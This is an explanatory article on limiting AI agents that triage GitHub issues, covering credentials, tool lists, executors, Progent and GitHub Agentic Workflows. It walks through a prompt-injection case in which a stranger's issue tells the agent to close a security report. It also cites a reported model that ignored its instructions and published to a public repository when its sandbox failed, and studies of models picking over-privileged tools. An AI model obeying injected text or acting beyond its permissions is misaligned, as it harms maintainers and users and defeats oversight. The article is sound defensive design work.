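# Limits and human approval for AI agents that handle software issues

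## What does an AI agent do with a software issue, and why limit it?

An issue agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to read reports filed about a software project and act on them. It may sort a report, answer it, assign it to someone, close it, or write code to fix the problem. Most of this happens on GitHub, a website where software projects keep their code and discuss it. Many of these projects are public, so their agents read text from strangers and act where everyone can see. The people who run these agents therefore restrict what they can do, partly through ordinary code and partly by requiring a person to approve some actions.

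### Issues, triage and the people who do it

A GitHub repository holds a project's code and the history of every change. It also has an issue tracker. Each issue is a numbered entry with a title, a description, comments and a state, either open or closed. Teams use issues to report bugs, suggest features and, according to GitHub, write down or discuss anything else they need to.

A label is a short tag on an issue. GitHub's *Managing labels* lists the nine that come with every new repository, including "bug", "duplicate", "question" and "wontfix". A pull request is a proposed change to the code. Its author prepares the change on a separate branch, other people comment on it line by line, and automated tests run against it. The change enters the main code only when somebody merges it. If the pull request's description contains a phrase such as "fixes" followed by an issue number, merging it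 also closes that issue.

Maintainers are responsible for the repository. They write code and documentation, answer issues, review pull requests and moderate discussions. GitHub's *Elevating open source contributors to open source maintainers* (2023) recommends sharing this work to prevent burnout. It also advises projects to give administrative access only to someone trustworthy who understands the project's vision and will stay, but an issue agent gets some of a maintainer's powers as soon as somebody installs it.

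Triage is the sorting of new issues. Under the *Issue Triage Guidelines* for Kubernetes, a large open source system for running software across many machines, a new issue starts with a label saying that it needs triage. Somebody then works out what kind of issue it is, because some reported "bugs" are requests for help that belong in a forum. For a real bug, the triager tries to reproduce the fault, sets a priority and searches for earlier reports of the same problem. If there is one, the triager tells the reporter, links to the original and closes the duplicate. If information is missing, the triager asks for it and closes the issue if 20 days pass without an answer. The issue also needs an owner, and one Kubernetes group asks people whether they will take an issue before assigning it to them.

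Some of this work has been automated for years. A Kubernetes bot marks an issue as stale after 90 days without activity and eventually closes it if nobody steps in. Anyone can predict what the bot will do from the date of the last comment. But deciding whether two reports describe the same fault, or whether a confused paragraph is a bug report or a question, requires reading the text. Projects now give this work to language models.

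### Six actions in an invented repository

In a hypothetical example, three maintainers spend their spare time looking after a public repository that holds a small library for reading calendar files. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue. The maintainers have installed an issue agent with six possible actions.

| Action | What the model has to supply | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add a label | An issue and a label | How maintainers filter and find the issue |
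| Post a comment | An issue and a text | Public text appears in the project's tracker |
| Ask for missing information | An issue and a list of questions | The issue waits for its reporter |
| Assign someone | An issue and a username | One person appears as responsible, and others may keep away |
| Close as duplicate | An issue and the earlier issue it repeats | The issue leaves the list of open work |
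| Open a pull request | A code change and a description | A change waits for review, and may close an issue on merging |

The agent can also search and read the code and the existing issues. Those steps change nothing in the repository, so they are not among the six.

### The agent loop

Suppose a user opens issue 412 to report that weekly meetings show up an hour late after the clocks change in March. Opening an issue is an event, and GitHub starts the agent's program in response. The program sends the model a prompt containing the maintainers' standing instructions, the text of issue 412 and a list of tools. A tool is an operation the program offers, such as "search issues" or "add label". The model can only output a request for an operation, not perform it.

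The model's first request is a search for "daylight saving". The program runs the search, and the results include issue 377. It adds the results to the history and sends the whole history to the model again. The model's next requests are to read the full text of issue 377, then to label issue 412 "bug", and then to post a comment to the reporter. The loop ends when the model produces an answer that contains no request.

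GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the company's Copilot command-line program, describes this division of labour: the program is "purely mechanical", and the model determines when to stop. Each pass through the loop is exactly one call to the model, and each call includes all earlier requests and results. Anthropic documents the same cycle for its coding agent, Claude Code. The operator can cap the number of passes or the money spent, and can place code between the model's request and its execution to change or block the request. Every control on an agent's actions depends on this gap between request and execution, because a request is only text until some program acts on it, and another program or a person can refuse it before then.

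Real issue agents can be very short. GitHub Next's *Meet the Workflows*, published in January 2026 by a GitHub team that had been running agents in its own repositories, prints one in full. The agent starts whenever someone opens or reopens an issue, and it has five minutes to finish. A header of a dozen or so lines gives it read access to issues and lists the seven labels it may add. The rest is two paragraphs and a short list of plain-English instructions for the model to find unlabeled issues, pick a suitable label for each, look into the code, and explain the choice to the reporter in a comment.

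### Pipelines and agents

Some programs that use a language model on issues don't work in this kind of loop. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025), a survey that currently covers 242 studies, distinguishes pipelines from agents by what determines the order of steps. In a pipeline, people set the stages in advance and the model does one assigned job at each stage. In an agent, the model chooses each action based on the result of the last one, so the order of steps is decided as the program runs.

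A pipeline for the calendar repository might always classify the issue, then search for duplicates, then draft a comment. The model could get any of these steps wrong, but it could never close issue 412 before searching, because the closing stage comes after the search. An agent with a good model will usually search first too, but nothing in the loop makes it do so. The agent's advantage is that it can adapt its steps to each issue. One report lacks a version number, another quotes a long error log that points straight to a file, and a fixed sequence wastes effort on both.

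Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering*, draw nearly the same distinction and add that a model free to make every decision often takes redundant steps, which makes it expensive to run. To address this, some of the systems they review fix certain phases and leave the rest open. GitHub Next's triage agent also combines the two approaches. Its trigger and list of labels are fixed, but the model is otherwise free to choose its steps. The difference between a pipeline and an agent is therefore one of degree. It matters for control because a maintainer can read through a pipeline's possible sequences of steps in advance, whereas an agent has too many to read, so it is more practical to limit its individual actions.

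### Two ways for it to go wrong

The first source of harm is an honest mistake. The agent in the calendar repository reads issue 412, finds issue 377, sees that both mention daylight saving, and closes 412 as a duplicate. But 377 was about all-day events, and the maintainers fixed it two releases ago. The fault in 412 is new and now has no open issue. The reporter may object or may switch to another library, and the maintainers may not notice the mistake. The Kubernetes group that asks before assigning also skips closed issues in its triage meetings, which is sensible but means it would not see a wrongly closed issue there.

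Better models make fewer mistakes of this sort, though the usual measurements cover little of triage. Both surveys define issue resolution as producing a patch, a change to the code, from an issue and a codebase, and Li and colleagues count an attempt as successful when the tests pass with the patch applied. On SWE-Bench Pro, a hard collection of such tasks, Jiang and colleagues cite a success rate of 80.3% for systems built on Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model of 2026, so about one attempt in five still fails. The tests also don't show whether the issue was a duplicate or whether somebody else had already started on it.

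The program that runs the model can add to the problem. According to GitHub, when Copilot's command-line program runs unattended and the model stops without declaring the task complete, the program inserts a message urging it to continue. The model is also told to make decisions and keep working if it has open questions. That may suit a coding task, but in triage an agent should often stop when it has an open question, which is why "ask for missing information" is a separate action.

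The other source is prompt injection, which requires an attacker. It is text in the material an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its operator. In the calendar repository, a stranger opens an issue that looks like a bug report but contains a sentence telling the agent to close issue 398, another user's report of a security flaw, as a duplicate. If the model complies, the security report disappears from the open list although no maintainer wanted that.

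Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) traces the weakness to the way developers build these programs. Developers combine their own instructions and untrusted content in a single prompt, then treat the output as though a firm boundary had separated the two. Security people compare this to SQL injection, an old attack in which a database executes user input as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately, but current language models enforce no equivalent separation. Government experts think the problem may never go away entirely and that defenders should concentrate on reducing its impact, according to Infosecurity Magazine's December 2025 report, *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

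Keeping strangers' text away from a triage agent would solve this, but the agent has to read that text to do its job. GitHub Next has a setting called lockdown mode that limits an agent to content from trusted users, and it names triage in public repositories as one of the rare cases where a maintainer might turn the setting off.

Both cases end in a wrong closure, though their causes differ. A limit on closing issues can address both because it doesn't depend on why the model tried to close one.

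### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a limit

Adding "never close an issue unless you are certain it is a duplicate" to the prompt is worthwhile and probably prevents many mistakes, but it cannot guarantee that the model will comply. The model receives the instruction as text along with the issue, the comments and the search results, all of which affect its output, and nothing checks that output against the instruction. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code distinguishes instructions, which shape what the model tries to do, from permission rules, which the program enforces and which determine what the model can do.

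An agent can also lose its instructions during a long session. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session nears that limit, Claude Code replaces the older part of the history with a summary. Anthropic warns that the summary may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation, and recommends putting lasting rules in a file that the program sends with every request. This keeps the rules in the model's input, but the model can still fail to follow them.

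A conflict between two instructions is harder to fix. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, instead opened a pull request on a public GitHub repository, as that project's own instructions asked, and that the sandbox meant to block outside access failed. So limits in code can fail too, but engineers can find and fix the flaw by inspecting the code, whereas no one can read a prompt and predict every case where a model will disregard it.

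GitHub Next's triage agent has both kinds of rule in one file: those the program enforces and those that depend on the model following instructions. The seven permitted labels are listed in both the English text and the header, and the program rejects any other label the model requests, such as "wontfix". The English text also includes an instruction to skip any issue that already has an assignee, but the header does not, so if the model overlooks the instruction, the label is still added. This hardly matters for a label, but a maintainer who used the same arrangement for closing issues would be relying on the model to follow the instruction every time.

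### Three means of limitation

A bounded action comes from a fixed, declared set, with limits on its arguments, its targets and how many times the agent can take it. Maintainers write these limits before any issue arrives, and the same limits apply to every issue. An example in GitHub's *IssueOps* allows a triage agent at most two comments per run. Another allows a planning agent at most six new issues, each with a title that begins "[task]". Anthropic describes two ways to limit a tool in Claude Code. An operator can remove the tool entirely, which hides it from the model, or apply a weaker limit that leaves it available and blocks only certain calls. In the calendar repository, a bound might restrict the agent to closing the issue that started the run. This would stop the injected request to close 398, because the stranger's own issue started that run. It would not stop the agent from closing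 412, which it did while handling 412 itself.

A policy check is ordinary code that examines each action before it takes effect and allows it, refuses it or sends it to a person. One check could refuse to close an issue as a duplicate if the earlier issue is itself closed. This would have prevented the mistaken closure of 412, because the maintainers had closed 377 long before. Another check could review the agent's previous steps and refuse any closure that did not follow a search, which would restore some of the fixed order built into a pipeline. Ordinary code can make these checks because they concern states and events, but it cannot tell whether two descriptions of a fault mean the same thing.

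An approval gate leaves that remaining judgement to a person, who accepts or rejects the action before it happens. A maintainer who reads 412 and 377 side by side will see in a minute that they differ. But a minute per closure adds up for three people with day jobs, and someone who receives a long run of requests tends to stop reading them. Teaching slides on agent permissions from UT Austin separate what an agent can touch from when it must ask, and attribute this fatigue to the asking. Once bounded actions and policy checks exist, they take almost no maintainer time per issue, so it makes sense to settle as much as possible with them and keep the gate for what is left.

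The loop continues whichever of the three refuses an action. When Claude Code blocks a request, the model receives the rejection as the result of its call. Anthropic notes that the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. An agent that cannot close issue 412 may instead post a comment telling the reporter that the problem is already fixed. That would mislead the reporter much as closing the issue would, so a limit on closing issues also requires a limit on what the agent can do instead.

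## What permission does each action need, and where should the limit be enforced?

An issue agent acts on GitHub through a credential, a secret key with a set of permissions attached. GitHub refuses any request those permissions don't cover, regardless of the model's output, so the credential is an obvious place to limit the agent. But GitHub's permissions are broad, and a single one covers five of the six actions in the calendar repository. The maintainers can't use it to allow labeling while forbidding the agent to close issues, so they need other limits as well.

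### Least privilege

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. Each unneeded permission gives a mistaken or hijacked agent one more way to do harm. GitHub applies the principle to GitHub Apps, which are programs registered with GitHub under their own identity. These apps have no permissions by default, and GitHub tells developers to select the minimum their app needs.

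Older GitHub credentials made it difficult to grant only the access an action needs. A classic personal access token with the "repo" scope gave access to all the data in every private repository its owner could reach, and it didn't need an expiration date. The fine-grained tokens that GitHub (2022) introduced have more than 50 permissions, each set to no access, read, or read and write. A maintainer can now create a token meant only for reading issues.

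Agents can also run on GitHub Actions, the service that runs a project's automated jobs. Each job gets a temporary credential, GITHUB_TOKEN, that expires when the job ends. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) lists 16 kinds of content that the token's permissions cover, including issues, pull requests and code (called "contents"). If the maintainers declare any permission in the workflow file, which describes the jobs, every permission they leave out is off. If they declare none, the repository's default applies, which can include write access to most of the 16, so adding a few lines to the file can remove much of the access a job doesn't need.

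### What the six actions require

The table assumes a public repository and an agent that works in the repository itself.

| Action | Permission | Can someone undo it? | Who sees it? | What else the permission allows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add a label | Issues: write | Yes, by removing the label | Anyone who views the issue | Commenting, assigning, closing and setting milestones, on any issue |
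| Post a comment | Issues: write | Partly: someone can delete it, but people may have read it | Anyone, and people who follow the issue get a notification | The other issue actions, and comments on pull requests |
| Ask for missing information | Issues: write | Partly: the reporter may already have spent time on an answer | Anyone, but mainly the reporter | The same as for a comment |
| Assign someone | Issues: write | Yes, by removing the assignee | Anyone, and the assignee gets a notification | The other issue actions |
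| Close as duplicate | Issues: write | Yes, by reopening the issue, if someone notices | Anyone, though the issue leaves the open list | The other issue actions |
| Open a pull request | Contents: write and Pull requests: write | Yes, by closing it, unless someone has merged it | Anyone | Changing code on other branches, and approving, closing or merging other pull requests |

GitHub's Issues permission has only three settings: none, read and write. *github app permissions details*, a help page for Typo, a product that connects to GitHub, describes the permission as covering issues and their "related comments, assignees, labels, and milestones". Typo also uses it to comment on pull requests. GitHub treats pull requests as issues for some purposes, such as when it lists a repository's issues. An agent that needs to add the label "bug" to issue 412 therefore needs write access, which also lets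 it close every issue in the repository and comment on every pull request.

Moazen and colleagues rate write access to issues as low risk, with spam and social engineering as the likely harms. They rate write access to pull requests as high risk and to contents as critical. That order makes sense if the main worry is an attacker altering the code. For triage, the rating for issues seems too low, because the same permission would let an agent close issue 398, the report of a security flaw, which would leave the flaw in place for longer. Still, a maintainer can reopen 398 in seconds, while malicious code may reach users before anyone finds it.

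GitHub also has roles, which apply to accounts rather than to single credentials. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists five for repositories that belong to an organization: Read, Triage, Write, Maintain and Admin. Someone with the Read role can open issues and close their own. Someone with the Triage role can also apply labels, set milestones, mark duplicates, hide comments, and close, reopen or assign any issue or pull request. Creating or deleting labels, editing other people's comments, transferring issues, pushing code and merging require at least the Write role. Only an Admin can delete an issue.

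The Triage role fits the first five actions well. If an organization owned the calendar repository, the maintainers could create a separate account for the agent, give it the Triage role, and have the agent use a token from that account. The agent couldn't change the code, even if someone gave the token too many permissions. But the maintainers couldn't use the role to allow labelling without also allowing closing. The role also lets the agent close pull requests, which none of the six actions requires.

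The sixth action can be done without write access to the original repository. Anyone with the Read role can send a pull request from a fork, which is their own copy of the repository. An agent with its own account could do the same, as outside contributors do, and would need write access only to its fork.

### Read access

Reading changes nothing in a repository, but an agent can reveal anything it has read. If it can read a private repository and comment in a public one, it may copy private text into a public comment, by mistake or by following an injected instruction. A leak is harder to undo than a wrongly closed issue, because deleting the comment doesn't help once a stranger has seen it.

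The calendar repository's code and issues are public, so an agent that reads them learns nothing secret. The danger is a credential with wider access, such as a maintainer's classic token, which also gives access to that person's private repositories. Some information about a public project is sensitive too. Moazen and colleagues rate most read permissions as low risk, but they rate access to security findings and access to alerts about vulnerable dependencies that the project has not yet fixed as medium. They rated the permissions for a public repository and treat those ratings as a minimum for private ones.

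Ordinary code can check where a comment is going, but it can't reliably recognise private information that the model has paraphrased. Withholding permission to read that information is safer, because the model can't reveal something it never received.

A read-only token may also allow some writes. In a GitHub community thread, *Fine-grained PAT with "read-only" Issues permissions can still create issues*, users report that such a token can open new issues in public repositories, apparently because the rules for public repositories override the token's settings. This comes from users, not GitHub, but maintainers can easily test it. If it holds for their token, a "read-only" agent can still publish what it has read.

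### Four places for a limit

Maintainers can put a limit in the prompt, in the list of tools the program offers the model, in the credential, or in an executor, which is a separate program that holds the write credential and carries out the actions an agent proposes. The table compares what each limit stops when the model makes a mistake and when injected text has hijacked it.

| Place | When the model errs | When text has hijacked the model |
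| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | Some mistakes | Nothing reliably |
| List of tools | Any action that no tool offers | The same, unless a remaining tool can reach GitHub some other way |
| Credential | Any action outside its permissions | The same, unless the agent can reach another credential |
| Executor | Any request that breaks its rules on arguments, targets or numbers | The same, but not a harmful request that obeys the rules |

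Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured how models choose between more and less powerful tools. Each of their 544 simulated scenarios gave the model a task and six tools that could each complete it. Three of the tools had more power than the task needed, for example because they required administrator access or exposed more data. The simulation made the less powerful tools fail for unrelated reasons, such as a lost connection. The model had five turns, and the researchers counted a case against it if it used a more powerful tool before trying all the less powerful ones.

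Six of the eleven models chose an overly powerful tool in more than 30% of cases. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Failures made a large difference. GPT-5.2 chose an overly powerful tool straight away in 5 cases, after trying one modest tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. An issue agent could behave similarly if its search tool timed out and a broader tool was available.

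The researchers then added a security principle to the prompt, instructing the model to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before choosing a stronger one. This reduced the problem in three small Qwen models, but the effect weakened once tools began to fail. Training one model to refuse harmful requests made it comply with far fewer of them, yet its use of overly powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at tool choice worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% while keeping its scores on three general tests within about one percent of their earlier values. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't prevent the model from using overly powerful tools.

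**The list of tools.** A model can't use a tool that the program doesn't offer, provided the program also rejects requests for unlisted tools. In Yang's scenarios, removing the three powerful tools would have prevented every bad choice, and the other three tools were sufficient. In practice the lists are often long. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to outside services. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that GitHub's official MCP server offers more than 90 tools, including one that deletes files. Most programs that connect to such servers provided no easy way to select a safe subset. Almost all enabled new tools automatically when a server added them, so the list could change after a maintainer had checked it.

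The tools themselves can also have broad access to the computer they run on. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, analysed the code of 2,562 MCP applications and found that 1,438 used network functions and 1,237 used system resources, with little isolation from the rest of the machine. Many of these applications surely need the network to do their job, so the counts don't show how much of this access is excessive.

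A short list of tools also fails if one of them is too general. If an agent can run any command and find a GitHub credential, it can send its own requests to GitHub, so removing "close issue" from the list achieves little.

GitHub enforces a credential's permissions itself, so they apply whichever tool or command sends the request, but they only help if somebody sets them narrowly. Moazen and colleagues examined 500 workflows from the most popular repositories that use GitHub Actions and found that 46.3% of the 12,915 jobs in them had more permissions than they needed. One reason is that all the steps in a job share the same token, even though outsiders often write those steps. A step that only needs to read a pull request can approve one if a later step has to post a review. When attackers compromised a step used by an estimated 23,000 repositories in March 2025, nothing confined it to the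 permissions it needed.

Granite, the system that Moazen and colleagues built, adds this limit. A separate controller keeps the real token and gives each step a stand-in. When a step sends a request to GitHub, the controller supplies the real token only if the step's own policy permits the request. In 42 over-privileged jobs, Granite removed write access from about 83% of the steps that had held it. Steps took 7.9% longer on average. The researchers also tested jobs from 46 repositories, and all worked as before except one that Granite blocked by design. The tests used ordinary workflows, not AI agents, but an agent that runs as one step among several shares its token in the same way.

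Granite still works with GitHub's own permissions, so it can't stop a step from misusing a permission the step needs. For example, an issue agent that has write access so it can add labels could also close every issue.

**The executor.** An executor can check the whole request before acting on it, including details that a permission doesn't cover. For example, according to HexDocs' *GitHub.Issues*, which documents a library for calling GitHub, a request to add labels removes every label from the issue if the list of labels is empty. A tool list that contains only "add labels" would allow this request, and so would the credential. An executor can refuse an empty list, any label outside the permitted seven, and any request about an issue other than 412. It can run after the agent has finished, as in GitHub Agentic Workflows, and some of its rules can depend on what has already happened to the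 issue.

### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that sits between an agent and its tools and inspects every call. A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and may set conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum value, a list of accepted values or a text pattern. In the calendar repository, one rule could allow "close issue" only when the issue number is 412. Progent applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. After blocking a call, it can end the run, ask the user, or return an error message so the agent can try something else.

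Writing separate rules for every task would take too long, so a language model writes the initial policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Suppose a user tells an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. At first the agent only needs to find that email. If the list includes posting a summary on Slack, the agent then needs more tools. But an email can also contain an attacker's instructions, and following those may require more tools too.

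Progent handles this by comparing the old policy with the new one. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. A change from P to P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one did not. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, checks this for each tool. Any other change needs approval. The agent's permissions can therefore shrink automatically but can't grow without approval, even if injected text has fooled the model that writes the policy.

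Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with prompt injection attacks. With GPT-4o as the agent, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without protection and 1.0% with Progent. On ASB, a second collection of attacks, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests the system approved every requested expansion, to imitate a careless user. The drop therefore came from the rules the model wrote, because the guarantee about expansions only matters if somebody sometimes refuses one. The initial policy alone brought the AgentDojo rate down to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few to check.

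GPT-4o is an old model, and later ones resist injected instructions better even without added protection. Against Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it. Across the agent models that Shi and colleagues tried, Progent left success on ordinary tasks unchanged or reduced it marginally. A simpler defence used a language model to identify tools the task didn't need, then removed them. It stopped fewer attacks and reduced success on ordinary tasks more. It could only remove a tool or leave it fully available, whereas Progent could keep the tool and restrict its arguments.

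*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent on three grounds. Progent covers only tool calls, so it doesn't address attacks on the text an agent writes. Its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people often get wrong. And malicious text in a tool's results may lead the update mechanism to loosen the limits. The solver prevents this only when the approver refuses the change. The first criticism matters a great deal for issue agents because much of their work is text. A rule can ensure that a comment goes to issue 412, but not that the comment is true. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, and the mistaken closure of 412 stayed within those permissions too.

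An issue agent has an advantage over the assistants in these tests because its job is the same on every run. Its maintainers can write one fixed policy by hand instead of having a model write a new one for each issue, and a stranger's text can't change that policy. On ASB, the researchers' hand-written rules stopped every attack.

However, handwritten rules only help if they allow or forbid some actions in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people without a software background to supervise a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its task. Some of them first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as deleting something or spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was running. Of the 148 excessive actions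 that then went through, a person approved 133 and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Maintainers know their project better than these participants knew the simulated tasks, but they could also choose "ask" for most actions. If they did so for closing issues, the executor would send every closure to a person and would not limit closures itself.

### GitHub's Copilot cloud agent

An agent that writes code needs permissions that rank as powerful on GitHub's access scale. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent is an example of how to confine them. It can take a task from an issue, study the repository, plan a solution and change the code on a branch. It can access only the repository it is working in, according to Microsoft's training page *Agent execution limits and protections*.

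GitHub also limits the agent to a single branch. If someone mentions the agent on an existing pull request, it can push to that pull request's branch. Otherwise it gets a new branch whose name begins with "copilot/". The agent can make simple pushes but can't run Git commands directly, and the repository's branch protection rules apply to it as they do to people. It can't mark its pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it. The person who asked for the work can't approve the pull request either, so if a project requires an approval, someone else has to review the code.

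By default, GitHub Actions workflows don't run on the agent's code until someone with write access has reviewed it and approved the run. This prevents unreviewed code from using the workflows' permissions and secrets. Maintainers can turn this protection off. GitHub also restricts the agent's internet access, because an agent that can read code or other sensitive information could leak it by accident or because of malicious input.

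If the agent misunderstands issue 412 or follows an instruction hidden in it, the result is a bad proposal on a separate branch. A reviewer can still miss the fault and merge the proposal.

GitHub also lets only people with write access start the agent, and it never passes the agent comments from anyone else. Like lockdown mode, this rule would make a triage agent nearly unusable in a public repository. For example, if the reporter of issue 412 added the missing version number in a comment, the agent wouldn't receive it until a maintainer passed it on.

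Copilot's automations, which start the agent on a schedule or in response to an event, are closer to triage. By default, they ignore events from people without write access. The calendar project's maintainers would have to change that setting for its agent to respond to new issues from the public, and strangers' text could then become part of the prompt. For that situation, GitHub has maintainers choose which tools an automation may use, so a labelling automation doesn't need to be given a tool that closes issues.

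## How can an agent propose changes without holding write access?

GitHub Agentic Workflows divides an agent's work between two jobs. In the first, a model with a read-only credential reads issues and records its proposed actions. In the second, ordinary code checks that record and carries out the actions the maintainers have allowed. Only the second job holds a write credential, and it starts after the model has finished.

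GitHub Next developed the system with Microsoft Research and another Microsoft team. GitHub released a technical preview in February 2026 and a public preview in June. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, dates the full release to 28 October, citing GitHub's changelog. Maintainers can choose which agent does the reading, and GitHub lists Copilot, Claude, Codex and Gemini. The limits belong to the workflow, so they stay the same when maintainers switch agents.

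### Compiling the workflow file

To set up triage this way, the calendar maintainers would write one text file like the one for GitHub Next's triage agent, with a header that lists the write operations the agent may request and plain-English instructions below it. A compiler would then turn the file into a standard GitHub Actions workflow. GitHub (2026) noted when it announced the public preview that the resulting workflow also follows any rules the organization already has for such workflows.

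In GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, the compiler reads the list of permitted operations, which GitHub calls safe outputs, and creates one tool for each. If the maintainers permit labels, comments and closures, the model gets tools for those but none for opening a pull request. The compiler also creates the executor's jobs and gives them the permissions that the permitted operations need.

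Every workflow also has a few tools that the maintainers don't have to list. The model can use them to report that nothing needed doing, that it lacked a tool or information, or that a technical failure stopped it. They are useful in triage because they let the model end a run without changing the issue.

If the header omits the list, the compiler adds a default permission to create one new issue per run. Omitting the list is therefore not enough to get an agent that only reads and reports to the log.

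The compiler also computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the header, which the system checks before each run. If someone edits the compiled file to remove a one-comment limit, the fingerprints no longer match and the run stops. The check does not stop someone who can edit the original file and recompile it. GitHub recommends branch protection and code review for that case, so maintainers should review changes to the original file as carefully as changes to the code.

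### The agent's container

When a user opens issue 412, GitHub starts the agent's job on a temporary virtual machine. Normally, any program on such a machine can read the keys stored in its configuration files and environment variables. *Under the hood*, GitHub's account of the system's security design, assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't.

GitHub runs the agent in a container, a closed-off part of the machine, with a firewall that lets it reach only approved internet addresses. The agent's calls to the language model go through a proxy that holds the provider's key, so the agent can use the model without having the key. A gateway holds the keys for other tools in the same way. One of these tools can read GitHub data but can't change it.

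The agent can still run commands, but by design there is no write credential it could find and use to get around its list of tools.

Keeping secrets away from the agent makes coding work harder, because an agent that fixes bugs needs compilers, scripts and much else installed on the machine. GitHub made the machine's files available read-only inside the container and covered selected folders with empty ones. The agent can run the installed compiler but can't alter it or see what the covered folders contain.

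A run also has a spending limit, which Rojas says is 1,000 AI credits ($10) by default. The limit stops an agent from looping all night on a confusing issue.

### From request to action

The agent reads issue 412, searches the earlier issues and calls the tool for adding a label. A small server in the agent's job checks that the request has the right fields and adds a line to a file, without contacting GitHub. The line is written in JSON, a text format that programs can read reliably, and records the type of action and its details, here an issue number and the label "bug". The server then returns a success message to the model, although nothing on GitHub has changed.

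The server can enforce some limits immediately. A comment may contain at most 65,536 characters, 10 mentions of other users and 50 links. If the model exceeds a limit, it gets an error with the limit and the actual number, and can shorten the comment and try again. The executor repeats these checks later because the server runs in the agent's own job, and GitHub allows for the possibility that the file has been tampered with.

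After the agent exits, GitHub Actions stores the file as an artifact, which is a file that one job leaves for another. The executor downloads it and takes each request through these steps in order:

1. Check that the request has the required fields and no others.
2. Count the requests of each type and compare the total with the maximum.
3. Clean the text.
4. Remove links to websites outside the approved list, if the maintainers have set one.
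5. Check that the agent may act on the target repository, if it is a different one.
6. Replace any placeholder for an issue the agent has just asked to create with that issue's real number.
7. Send the request to GitHub.

A request that fails any of the first six steps never reaches GitHub.

The cleaning in step 3 prevents a comment from triggering commands or unwanted notifications. Many projects have bots that run commands found in comments, so a comment that begins with "/close" might close an issue even if the agent has no permission to close anything. The executor puts a backslash before the command to disable it. It adds a space after the @ sign in mentions of people outside an approved list, so they don't get notifications. It also removes hidden comments from the text.

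For the six actions in the calendar repository, the specification sets these defaults:

| Action | Operation | Default maximum per run | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add a label | add_labels | 3 | The label must already exist in the repository |
| Post a comment | add_comment | 1 | The limits on length, mentions and links apply |
| Ask for missing information | add_comment | Counts as a comment | The same as for any comment |
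| Assign someone | assign_to_user | 1 | The person must have access to the repository |
| Close as duplicate | close_issue | 1 | The executor posts an explanation before closing |
| Open a pull request | create_pull_request | 1 | Same repository only, and a draft unless the maintainers choose otherwise |

The executor's credential still can't be narrower than GitHub's permissions allow, and its access to labels covers both issues and pull requests. But the executor's code performs only the operations in the header, and a stranger's text can't make it do anything else.

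### The four requirements

GitHub sets four requirements for this separation. The main one is that the agent must run without any permission to write to GitHub. Let P be the set of permissions that the agent's job has, and let W be the set of all write permissions, such as those for issues, pull requests and code. For every workflow,

P ∩ W = ∅,

which means that the two sets have no element in common. This must hold throughout the run, so nobody may grant the agent a write permission for a moment and then withdraw it.

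An agent with read-only permissions could still do harm if it stole the executor's credential or came across it by accident, for example in a leaked file. The agent must therefore also have no way to reach that credential while it runs.

The agent must also send requests to the executor only as stored artifacts. An environment variable, a network connection or a shared folder would be quicker, but none leaves a record that people can inspect afterwards. Finally, each of the executor's jobs must have only the permissions its operations require. For example, a job that creates issues gets write access to issues but not to pull requests.

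A script can check one of these requirements by reading the compiled workflow and reporting any write permission in the agent's job. It is harder to show that no credential can leak, because people have to examine every connection between the two jobs and may miss one. The formula defines what the system must guarantee but doesn't prove that a particular version meets that guarantee. GitHub's draft recommends a standard set of conformance tests for a future version but doesn't include one.

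### One good label, one bad label and three comments

Suppose the maintainers allow the seven labels from GitHub Next's triage workflow and at most two comments per run. While handling issue 412, the agent requests the label "bug", which is on the list, and "wontfix", which isn't. It also requests three comments, one each to explain the label, ask for the version number and suggest a workaround.

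If an agent requests three comments and the maximum is two, the executor rejects all three. GitHub requires it to reject every request of a type when their number exceeds the maximum, because carrying out only some of them could leave things in an inconsistent state. For instance, the third comment might correct the first. The error message must give the number of requests, the maximum and a summary of each rejected comment.

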